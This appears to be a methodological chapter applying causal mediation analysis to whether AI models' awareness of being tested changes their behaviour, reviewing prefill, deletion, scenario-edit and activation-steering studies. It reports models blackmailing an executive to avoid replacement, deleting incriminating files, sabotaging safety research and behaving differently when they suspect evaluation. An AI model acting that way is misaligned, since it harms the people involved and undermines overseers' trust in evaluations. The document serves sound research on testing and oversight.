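Bullock, Green and Ha, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), welcome experiments on mediators but warn that they do not remove all threats to inference. For example, a manipulation aimed at one mediator usually changes others too. Suppose the alarming task makes 40 in 100 women more anxious and 30 in 100 more curious, and that only curiosity affects the choice of company, raising the probability of choosing it by 50 percentage points. The task then adds 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the share choosing company.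 An experimenter who attributes this increase to anxiety will estimate an effect of 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 when the true effect is zero. Randomly assigning the task does not prevent this error, because the task caused the curiosity.

They also stress that effects differ among people. As in a causal chain, the women whose anxiety the task changes may not be typical of those who respond to the threat. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, show that without further assumptions, a treatment's average effect on a mediator can neither establish nor rule out a mechanism. If a threat makes half the participants more anxious and calms the other half by the same amount, it has no average effect on anxiety, yet its whole effect on behaviour could occur through anxiety.

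The manipulation of the mediator needs its own manipulation check, to show how much the task changed anxiety after each threat and whether it also changed curiosity, distrust or tiredness. In a blocking design, she should compare anxiety between the two threats among women who received the block. If the severe threat normally adds 2 points of anxiety and still adds 1 point despite the block, the block has removed only half of the threat's effect on anxiety, so a remaining effect on company is not evidence against anxiety as the mediator.

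The same applies to information. Someone who reads that a nominee is a Republican may not believe it, so an eliminated effect near zero could mean either that party does not matter or that the statement did not change what people believed about the nominee's party. As with other checks, the experimenter can ask a separate group what they believed about it.

### Using several dissimilar manipulations

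No check can cover every state that a manipulation might have changed. An experimenter can reduce the resulting doubt by changing the mediator in several ways that are unlikely to share side effects. The following figures are invented.

| Manipulation | Change in share anxious | Change in share choosing company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about a frightening event | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0.5 |
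| Slow breathing | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.5 |
| Sedative | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.5 |

Writing may stir up memories, slow breathing occupies a woman's attention, and a sedative makes her drowsy. These side effects could explain the results without anxiety only if memories, distraction and drowsiness each happened to change the choice of company in proportion to the change in anxiety. Three different writing tasks would be much less convincing, because all three could stir up memories. Even dissimilar manipulations may share a side effect that is closely tied to the target, as when everything that reduces anxiety also reduces physical arousal.

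Disagreement is harder to interpret. If the sedative lowered the choice of company by 0.27 instead of 0.15, drowsy women might want to be left alone, or the sedative might work on women whose anxiety matters more to their choice. Measuring drowsiness would help decide between these explanations. Repeating the comparison among women with similar background traits would also help, because the women who respond to each manipulation would then be more alike.

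Bullock and Green later developed a related approach, implicit mediation analysis, in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*. The experimenter adds or removes features of the treatment so that each version should engage some mediators and not others. Schachter could have given some of the women in the severe condition a full account of the shocks and the purpose of the study, leaving the pain as frightening as before but giving them less to find out from each other. If they still wanted company as much as the women who heard no explanation, curiosity would be a less likely reason. Randomization protects this comparison from confounding, and the experimenter does not have to measure anxiety or curiosity. But she does not learn the size of an indirect effect, and she still needs evidence, preferably from a pilot study, that the explanation satisfied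 the women's curiosity without also calming them.

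## Judging whether a model's stated understanding caused its behaviour

Claims that a language model behaved well because it recognized a test often rest on remarks in its written reasoning, which have the same role as Schachter's anxiety ratings. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on evaluation awareness, and says such models recognize tests and alter their responses. The claim that these models recognize tests and the claim that recognition changes their responses each need their own evidence.

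### What the model represents, writes and answers

A statement in the reasoning text is evidence about the supposed mediator, the model's internal representation of its situation. But writing "this is probably a test" can also influence the model's action directly, because a language model produces each word from all the text before it, including its own. A model can also recognize a test and act on that recognition without writing anything about it.

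A model's answer to a comprehension question, such as "Were you being tested?", is separate from both what it understood when it acted and what it did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking afterwards does not reveal whether the model recognized the evaluation while it was answering the original prompt. A researcher can keep the question from changing the behaviour by copying the transcript just before the action, asking the question in one copy and letting the other continue. But the model may still reach its answer only because the question raised the possibility of a test.

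A model's unprompted statements can differ from its answers when asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. Two Claude models differed in how often they mentioned evaluation unprompted, although both could tell evaluation from deployment when asked. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing an evaluation, verbalizing that recognition and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on synthetic documents about evaluation design made models score as safer without any verbalized awareness.

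The same problem affects claims that a model understood the harm it was doing. In a discussion of its audits, Anthropic asks whether a model that complied with a harmful request failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and proceeded anyway. If the model later agrees that the request was harmful, it may be considering the harm for the first time. Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of it.

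### Blackmail and the word "real"

The best-known example of splitting results by a model's stated belief is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 acted as an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it that day was having an affair. The researchers added a notice saying that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and told it to consider which before proceeding.

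In 500 runs, the model stated that the deployment was real in 107 (21.4 percent), that it was in an evaluation in 324 (64.8 percent), and neither in the remaining 13.8 percent. It blackmailed the executive in about 59 of the "real" runs (55.1 percent) and about 21 of the "evaluation" runs (6.5 percent).

The notice and the scenario were the same throughout, so differences between prompts cannot explain the gap, but chance differences early in the reasoning could. In one run, the model might begin by reasoning as the company's agent, which would make it more likely both to treat the company as real and to defend the agent's position. In another, it might examine the scenario from outside and identify both its contrivances and the ethical objections to blackmail. Causation could also run the other way, with an early leaning towards blackmail making the verdict "real" more likely because it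 fits the action. The model wrote its verdict before it acted, but that does not establish which internal process came first.

The limit on bias used earlier for loneliness shows roughly how strong a confounder would have to be to produce the whole gap of 48.6 percentage points. Suppose that reasoning in the agent's voice raises the probability of blackmail by 70 points, whatever the verdict. This style would then have to be about 69 points more common in the "real" runs. Such a large difference would be surprising for a background trait measured separately, but it is less surprising here because the style and the verdict appear in the same few paragraphs of reasoning. The gap may well include a real effect of stated or unstated belief, but its size is not an estimate of that effect.

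The notice probably changed the behaviour. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 percent of runs when it faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, and in 86 percent when it faced replacement alone. With it, the overall rate could not have exceeded 30 percent, even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail. The rate in the "real" runs was 55 percent, well below either default rate, so these runs seem to differ from ordinary runs in more than the stated verdict. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion that models may ordinarily assume their situation is real, which it based on only the "real" runs reproducing the high default rates.

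*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives another reason to suspect the notice. In agentic misalignment scenarios, removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Telling a model to think about its own situation may therefore create the state or statement that the researcher then analyses. Anthropic also cautions that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, and that its conclusions about the split are uncertain.

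### Different results for the same model

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows no such split in a different task. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked it to improve an email to investors. According to a legal review in the company's files, its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The researchers counted a run as whistleblowing if the model added such concerns to the email. It did so at nearly the same rate whether or not it mentioned a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, likewise found that Kimi K2.5 was about as likely to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario when it mentioned an evaluation as when it did not.

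Singh and colleagues infer that the model noticed the setting was artificial but did not adjust its behaviour to suit the evaluation. This is reasonable, but comparing runs that mention the test with runs that don't does not establish it. If the model recognized the test in every run and mentioned it in only a few, it had the same belief in both groups. The similar rates are therefore better evidence that mentioning the test made little difference than that recognizing it made little difference.

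Models tend to refuse harmful requests more often when they say they are being evaluated. Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom examined this verbalized awareness on about 19 benchmarks in a joint study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that models mentioned an evaluation in about 3 to 6 percent of runs, and that their refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those runs.

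Part of such a gap can come from the requests themselves. Suppose a model refuses a request for bomb instructions in 90 percent of runs and mentions a test in 40 percent. It refuses an ambiguous chemistry question in 20 percent and mentions a test in 5 percent. Within each request, it refuses equally often with or without the remark. If the researcher pools 1,000 runs of each, the model refuses in 82 percent of the 450 runs with the remark and 47 percent of the 1,550 runs without it. The 35-point gap arises entirely because the more alarming request produces more refusals and more remarks.

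*Tracing eval awareness* compares runs of the same question, which removes confounding by the question but not by the course of the reasoning. Anthropic's 500 runs have the same problem. In *Tracing eval awareness*, the remaining gap in refusals varied considerably over the model's training.

Training may have tied the remark to refusal. One stage of Olmo 3's training used responses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On a set of 6,735 safety prompts, 21 percent of these responses mentioned a test. If they also tended to refuse, Olmo could have learned the remark and the refusal as parts of one style of answer.

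### A mediation effect that disappeared

Randomizing a cue helps with part of the problem. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied whether models' own values biased their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. In almost all models, this sentence raised verbalized awareness and reduced bias. Among the models shown, runs that mentioned an evaluation were also less biased than runs that did not.

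The regression procedure described earlier is used to detect results like these, but the experiment supports only the claims that the sentence affects awareness and that it affects bias, not the claim that awareness affects bias. The sentence might reduce bias by making caution seem appropriate, whether or not the model mentions an evaluation. The check is also incomplete for some closed models, because the published summaries of their reasoning may leave out remarks in the full reasoning.

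*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft technical report, tested mediation more directly. It gave Qwen3-235B prompts that raised safety concerns, each with and without a note saying that this was an evaluation. It then compared the note's effect on refusal between prompts where the model remarked on being tested in only one version and prompts where it did so in neither. If the remark mediates the effect, the note should increase refusals more where it leads to the remark.

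The first sample appeared to confirm this. In 63 pairs where the remark changed, the additional effect was +0.222, or 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from +0.014 to +0.429. Jonnalagadda then preregistered a replication on different prompts. In 100 such pairs, the additional effect was −0.017, with an interval from −0.175 to +0.139.

The replication also shows why a total effect is not evidence for a particular mediator. In 92 pairs where the model wrote nothing that the judge counted as awareness, with or without the note, the note still raised refusals by about 22 points (interval from 10 to 34).

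The replication does not rule out mediation. Its interval excludes an additional effect as large as the original estimate but allows one of up to 14 points. The two estimates differ by 0.239, and their published intervals imply a 95 percent interval for that difference from about −0.02 to 0.50. The first result could have been a fairly lucky draw from a small or absent effect. Averaging the two estimates would not be neutral, because Jonnalagadda chose to replicate the first after seeing that it looked promising.

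Even if the replication had succeeded, the design would have been open to confounding. The note is randomly assigned to prompts, but it does not determine whether the remark appears. The remark may appear on the same prompts where a mention of evaluation would increase refusals anyway.

### Inserting a statement

A researcher can instead write the remark into the model's reasoning as a "prefill", meaning text placed in the model's own turn, and let the model continue. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) used this method on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with harmful requests from the FORTRESS benchmark.

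They first found that the refusal rate varied with the kind of test the model mentioned. In ordinary runs, the model refused 34.7 percent of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities (for example, whether it follows formatting instructions), and 79.8 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its safety (for example, its boundaries). Combining both kinds of remark into one measure of awareness hides this large difference in refusal rates.

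For the experiment, Zhuang and Aranguri took one run without any mention of a test for each of 52 requests. They replaced a randomly located sentence in the reasoning with a remark and generated 50 continuations. The results for several remarks were:

| What the inserted remark said the user might be testing | Refusals | Difference from "testing me" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to follow complex instructions | 48.8% | −9.9 points |
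| The model "for capabilities" | 55.9% | −2.8 points |
| The model, with no purpose stated | 58.7% | 0 |
| Whether it can generate such content | 61.6% | +2.9 points |
| The model "for safety" | 61.7% | +3.0 points |
| Whether it will generate harmful content | 68.5% | +9.8 points |
| Ability to refuse | 70.7% | +12.0 points |

Of the 11 specific remarks, 10 shifted compliance in the predicted direction relative to the general remark that the user was testing the model. Remarks about safety reduced compliance, and remarks about capabilities increased it, except for the one about generating such content. A similar experiment on OLMo-3-32B-Think showed the same broad pattern.

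This is much better evidence than the split in ordinary runs, because Zhuang and Aranguri decided which remark each continuation would follow. It shows that the wording affected compliance, but not how much the model's unedited recognition of a test affects it, since they compared remarks about testing with each other. They would need to insert an unrelated sentence to separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of interrupting the reasoning.

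The size of the difference also depends heavily on wording. The remarks about following complex instructions and about the ability to refuse differ by 21.9 points, but the phrase "ability to refuse" itself suggests a refusal, as Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge. The more closely matched phrases "for capabilities" and "for safety" differ by only 5.8 points. Most of the larger difference also comes from 21 of the 52 requests, and the difference across the other 31 is 4.6 points. These results suggest that the kind of test mentioned can matter, but that how much it matters varies with the phrase and the request.

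### Deleting a statement

The model might rarely write an inserted remark at that point on its own, so Zhuang and Aranguri also looked at runs in which it had mentioned a test without any insertion. They generated new continuations from just before the remark and compared them with continuations from just after it.

Qwen3-32B wrote the same kind of remark again in 66 percent of the continuations that started before it, and more than half of these repetitions came in the next sentence. The request and the earlier reasoning therefore seem to have largely determined whether the remark would appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes related work by Aranguri that could detect a difference between evaluation and deployment prompts before the model had generated any reasoning, which also suggests that the prompt largely determines how likely the remark is. In Kimi K2.5, by contrast,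 Aranguri and Bloom had found that the remark itself drove the change in compliance.

Keeping only the continuations in which the remark did not reappear may not isolate the remark's effect, because whether it reappeared was an outcome of the cut, just as failing an attention check can be an outcome of a threat. The continuations without it may have taken a different direction for other reasons. Where the original remark concerned capabilities, the model refused in 32.9 percent of the continuations without it and 54.0 percent of those in which it reappeared, but Zhuang and Aranguri decline to draw a causal conclusion from such comparisons for this reason.

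The reported figures allow a comparison that includes every continuation. When the remark concerned capabilities, the model refused in 45.5 percent of continuations that retained it and 45.7 percent of those that began before it. When the remark concerned safety, the figures were 74.6 and 73.5 percent. Cutting the remark made almost no difference on average, but the remark reappeared in most of the continuations it was cut from. As with a weak writing task meant to calm people, we can infer little from the small average effect about what would happen if the intervention worked in every run.

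Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed the remarks more thoroughly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. These models were trained to add more type hints to Python code in evaluations than in deployment. Type hints are labels that state what kind of data a piece of code expects. They are harmless and easy to count, so they serve as a visible sign that the model is treating a prompt as an evaluation.

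Montoya and colleagues replaced passages of each model's reasoning with new ones generated by the same model until no mention of evaluation was detected. A primary model based on Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations, and a smaller model based on Qwen3.5 used them 65.3 points more often. These models therefore did not need to mention evaluation in their reasoning to show the behaviour.

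Each gap resembles a controlled direct effect of the evaluation context with the statement set to "absent". It does not measure how much of the effect ordinarily passes through the statement. The researchers had also built the link between evaluation and type hints into the models, so the results show that such behaviour can persist without the statement, but not how common this is in models trained for other purposes. Resampling also introduces some selection, because it keeps only passages that happen not to mention evaluation.

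*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* studied similar type-hint models and found that they verbalized nearly all of their evaluation awareness by default. They showed significant unverbalized awareness when the researcher told them to answer immediately without reasoning. This is compatible with the resampling result, since a remark can accompany the behaviour almost every time the model is free to write it, and the behaviour can still persist when something prevents the remark.

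### Why editing the words does not set the belief

A deletion experiment can badly mislead a researcher about whether recognizing a test caused a model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognizes a test in 80 of 100 runs, refuses in those 80 runs because it recognizes the test, and mentions the test in 40 of them. If the researcher deletes every mention, she will still find 80 refusals. She can conclude that the mentions had no effect, but not that recognition had none.

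Inserting a sentence can also make awareness appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose recognizing a test has no effect on refusal, but a sentence containing the word "refuse" makes refusal a more likely continuation. Inserting "the user might be testing my ability to refuse" will then increase refusals, and the researcher may report the sentence's effect as an effect of awareness.

The inserted sentence may also change how the model internally represents its situation, since the model processes the sentence before continuing. But the researcher does not know how large this change is, or whether the resulting state resembles the one that arises when the model notices clues in the scenario. Inferring an effect of the belief therefore requires the consistency assumption as well as random assignment of the text.

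Models can also stay consistent with earlier text for reasons unrelated to its truth. Singh and colleagues attributed a case of deception by DeepSeek-R1 to consistency with its own previous behaviour, which the researchers had constructed. They did not see this pattern in the other models they studied. In a model with this tendency, inserting "this is real" could change behaviour because the model keeps later text consistent with earlier text, even if its representation of the scenario is otherwise unchanged.

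### When the model notices the edit

Inserted text can also seem foreign to the model, which directly threatens the consistency assumption. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with low-stakes preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere.

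Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and none of the unedited text. For edits to reasoning, the rate rose from 35 percent to 95 percent with the strongest prompting the researchers tried. A low rate when the model is asked a simple question therefore does not show that it has no information about the edit.

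Detecting an edit and resisting it did not always occur together. In the reasoning condition, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6 percent of trials. In 25 percent of all trials it did so without flagging the text, and in 11 percent it flagged the text but still followed it. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made several Anthropic models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended more on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference. Returning to its usual answer therefore does not prove that a model recognized the edit.

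These figures probably do not transfer exactly to experiments on test awareness. The researchers could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they placed a visible block of reasoning in the response. The questions used to detect awareness of edits can also prompt the model to look for them. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the instructions give a 50 percent chance that researchers wrote the start of the response, and list signs such as a sudden change of style. A positive answer shows what a model can infer when asked, which may differ from what affects it in an ordinary run.

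When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the replacement without prompting. Failure to mention the replacement is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't notice it. Even accurate detection may rest on superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, a software tool had inserted hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as a sign that the text was not its own. Removing the tags substantially changed the results.

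Wang and colleagues call recognition of inserted text a "substantial confound" for some methods. If a model reacts equally to the insertion of two remarks, that reaction cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. But if the remark about safety seems more out of place than the remark about capabilities, some of the difference between the results may be a reaction to the edit. Most of Zhuang and Aranguri's remarks used phrases that Qwen3-32B often wrote itself, which should reduce this problem without eliminating it.

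A researcher can reduce it further by inserting remarks from other runs of the same prompt and by including an equally natural remark unrelated to testing. She should measure both detection and resistance, but she should not drop the runs in which the model flags the edit, because the inserted remark may determine which runs those are.

### Editing the scenario instead

A researcher can change the documents a model reads instead of inserting words into its reasoning. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals from its scenarios, no model resorted to blackmail. This shows that at least one of those features contributed to the blackmail, but not which understanding of the scenario mediated the effect.

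Singh and colleagues used many such edits to investigate why Kimi K2.5 warned investors. It did so in 65 percent of runs with the original documents. The rate fell to 0 when they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and to 35 percent when they removed the ethically related content. Edits aimed at legal concerns, risk and harm to investors each changed the rate by roughly 10 percentage points. A combination of edits reduced it to about 3 percent.

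The 30-point drop is an effect of the ethical content, because the researchers decided which version the model read. They excluded the runs in which the model mentioned an evaluation, fewer than 10 percent of the total. This could bias the comparison, as excluding people who fail a check can. But even if they had excluded 10 percent of the runs from each version, and all of those runs had gone against the result, including them would still leave a drop of about 17 points.

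It is harder to say what the ethical edit changed inside the model. Removing evidence of human rights abuses may make the situation seem less wrong, but it can also make the client less of a legal or financial risk. Singh and colleagues raise the general question of how to determine what a counterfactual edit changes. A calming remark that also satisfies curiosity presents the same difficulty. An edit that removes a reason to suspect a test may also make a scenario less dangerous, shorter or less ambiguous.

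Their other results suggest that ethics was only part of the explanation. With the content held constant, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the information in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 percent when writing to a reporter, 23 percent when writing to a regulator and 11 percent when writing to landlords. A motive to expose wrongdoing to someone who could act on it does not easily explain why the model warned the board more often than the regulator. The recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered as well. The model's justifications were a poor guide to how much each factor mattered. It cited many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, even though the ethical content had the largest effect.

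The effect of one edit can also depend on which other edits the researchers have already made. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but noticeably reduced whistleblowing after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern. Suppose a model warns investors whenever a document contains at least one of two serious problems. If a document contains both, the model will keep warning investors until both are removed, so a researcher who tried only single edits would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Researchers therefore cannot treat the 30-point drop as the fixed share of whistleblowing due to ethics, because the drop could change if the rest of the documents did.

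Scenario edits can support a claim that particular content caused a behaviour. For a claim about test awareness, the researcher could again use several dissimilar manipulations, such as varying the realism of names, the plausibility of the task and an explicit statement about deployment, while keeping the harm and the available actions the same. If all three changed misbehaviour in proportion to their effect on independent measures of whether the model recognised the test, awareness would be a better explanation than the side effects of any one edit. She would still have to infer the model's awareness, because the edits directly change only its evidence about its situation.

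## Changing a model's internal representation of its situation

A researcher can edit the scenario to change the evidence a model receives, or edit the model's reasoning to change the text it continues from. With access to the model's internals, the researcher can also change the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. By contrast, no experimenter could repeat Schachter's session while holding one part of a woman's brain in a state recorded earlier.

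### Replacing an activation

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, and for each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. Given the same text, it computes the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences. A researcher who suspects that a particular component carries the effect of a cue can therefore take these steps:

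1. Run the model without the cue and record the component's activation, M(0).
2. Run it with the cue and record the outcome, Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run it with the cue again, replace the component's activation with the value from step 1, and let the later layers compute as usual.

Step 3 produces the outcome Y(1, M(0)), which cannot be observed in an ordinary experiment. In the following invented example, the cue is a sentence saying that the system is live, and the outcome is the probability that the model's next token begins a command to delete a protected record.

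| Cue | Component's activation | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.2 (natural) | 10% |
| Present | 0.8 (natural) | 50% |
| Present | 0.2 (inserted) | 20% |
| Absent | 0.8 (inserted) | 25% |

The total effect of the cue is 40 percentage points. With the cue present, the indirect effect through the component is 50 − 20 = 30 points. The direct effect, with the component held at its untreated value, is 20 − 10 = 10 points. With the cue absent, the indirect effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points.

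This is the crossover design, with no carry-over because every run starts afresh. The researcher still has to align the two prompts, for example by replacing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same number of tokens. Long answers are harder to handle because once two runs have produced different words, an activation recorded in one has no obvious corresponding position in the other.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They replaced the occupation in prompts such as "The nurse said that" with a word like "man" and measured how much of the resulting change in GPT-2's choice of pronoun passed through individual components. Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022)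 used a related method and traced factual recall largely to the middle layers. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a layer's importance in this kind of tracing hardly predicted how well editing that layer would change the fact.

### What the component represents

The 30 points in the example passed through a component, but the researcher does not know whether that component is the model's representation of its situation. It might instead represent how much harm a deletion would do, and a sentence about real customers would change that too. A small indirect effect would also be ambiguous, because the model may represent its situation in many components, and the others would still carry the cue's effect.

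Researchers usually look for a model's representation of its situation with a linear probe, which scores each list of activations by how far it lies along one direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and tested them on benchmark questions and requests from real users. In each of six open-weight models, the probe at the best layer ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user request over 70 percent of the time. The benchmark questions and user requests also differ in topic, style and length, so this result does not show that the probe detects a belief about testing.

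The probe's score was barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than that of random directions. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it seems, because the models rarely mentioned tests, which limits how high the correlation could be. The model with the highest rate showed some sign of awareness in 6.1 percent of its answers. Even a probe that ranked those answers above all the others would have a correlation of only about 0.41. For the model with the lowest rate, 0.17 percent, the maximum is about 0.07.

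### Activation steering

A researcher who has found a direction can push the model along it. This is activation steering, and a common version works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what they imply about the situation.
2. Record the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the deployment activations from the evaluation activations and average the differences. Call the result v.
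4. While the model processes a new prompt, add a multiple of v to its activations at that layer:

new activation = old activation + αv

In steering, the researcher chooses a coefficient α. A positive α pushes the model towards "evaluation" and a negative α towards "deployment". A large α can produce activations that no prompt would, whereas activation replacement inserts a value that the component had in another run. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering towards evaluation raised a judge's rating of stated awareness by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but one model gave empty answers at many of the settings.

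*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations paper by Hua, Qin and colleagues, tested steering on model organisms. Like those of Montoya and colleagues, these models were built to add Python type hints when they recognised an evaluation. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua reports that steering made the models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise trigger the evaluation behaviour, and vice versa. Steering worked even when an evaluation cue remained in the prompt. Type hints are a well-chosen outcome because a direction that happened to affect caution or ethics would be unlikely to change them. But here too the researchers had built in the link between recognising an evaluation and changing behaviour, so the result does not show that ordinary models depend on such a link when they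 refuse or misbehave.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three models without building in a link between test awareness and behavior. They trained a probe to separate reasoning passages that mentioned a test from passages that only worked on the task, and it was 93 to 95 percent accurate. They then edited the models' weights by adding the probe's direction to the 800 most closely aligned rows or subtracting it from them. The edits changed stated awareness as intended. In QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, one edit lowered it from 17.7 to 0.8 percent and the other raised it to 57.9 percent.

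To measure behaviour, they gave the models harmful tasks such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often each model called the tool that would produce the document. These are the results for tasks that named real institutions:

| Model | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

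Raising awareness of being tested made two of the models much more compliant, perhaps because harm seems not to count in a test. In Qwen3-32B, suppressing this awareness doubled compliance, which Abdelnabi and Salem interpret as a sign that hidden thoughts of testing had been making the model less compliant. That is possible, but raising awareness also increased compliance in this model, and edits that damaged its tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern. The suppressing edits could be five times as strong as those that raised awareness, and the main results include no random edit of the same size for comparison.

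In QwQ-32B, the edits that raised test awareness also increased the share of answers that treated the scenario as fictional, from 32.0 to 71.2 percent. Unedited models complied far more often when the institution was invented than when it was real (69.7 against 36.2 percent in QwQ-32B). The extra compliance may therefore come from a belief that nothing in the scenario exists rather than a belief that someone is testing the model.

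### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a steering experiment with a random control. The researchers used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model's output mentioned a test in over 80 percent of the scenarios, and the model never misbehaved.

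The researchers then steered against 14 directions. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, each active on a narrow range of text. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

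Steering against each of the 14 directions reduced mentions of testing. For some directions, misconduct rose, mostly to between 1 and 5 percent and at most to 8 or 9 percent. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features reduced mentions less and produced no misconduct. The four directions from prompt pairs varied in length, and the random features were not matched to them in strength.

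The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned a test every time, and steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. A version of the model from earlier in training was more sensitive to steering. Even with steering, the final model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the original 100 scenarios and over 40 percent of the sabotage ones. If steering removed most of the new model's awareness of testing, that awareness cannot account for all of its better conduct.

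In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, while the steered model deleted them. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the unsteered model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. It also acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, because the steered model did not discuss the deletion, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

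A more specific worry is that the directions combine awareness with ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to encode it. This argument is fairly convincing for the prompt pairs but less so for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". A model less able to represent fraud might still suspect a test but delete evidence because it no longer recognized the deletion as fraud. This feature was one of two that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in a further set of 50 simulated conversations.

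Results for later Claude models are mixed. Hua notes that steering Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its stated awareness but had little effect on misconduct. Steering Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to the summary page *Evaluation Awareness*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that its awareness had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour.

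### When a direction affects behaviour by itself

Steering, like a writing task meant to alarm people, must affect the outcome only through the state it targets. A direction extracted from a few prompts may also contain something that changes behaviour directly. The model's awareness of its situation and its behaviour would then change together even if neither affected the other.

Suppose a steering direction of length 1 has two perpendicular components, 0.8 units of awareness and 0.6 units of caution. Each unit of caution adds 10 percentage points to the refusal rate, and awareness adds nothing. Steering by −5 lowers awareness by 4 units and caution by 3, so mentions of testing become rare and refusal falls by 30 points. Steering by −2.5 has half the effect, so awareness and refusal appear to have a convincing dose-response relation.

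Steering along a random direction as a control would not expose the mistake. In a model with 5,120 activations per token, such as QwQ-32B, a random direction overlaps with any given direction by about 0.011 on average. Steering by 5 along it would therefore change caution by about 0.055 units and refusal by about half a percentage point. This control shows that the result is specific to the chosen direction, but not which part of that direction produced it.

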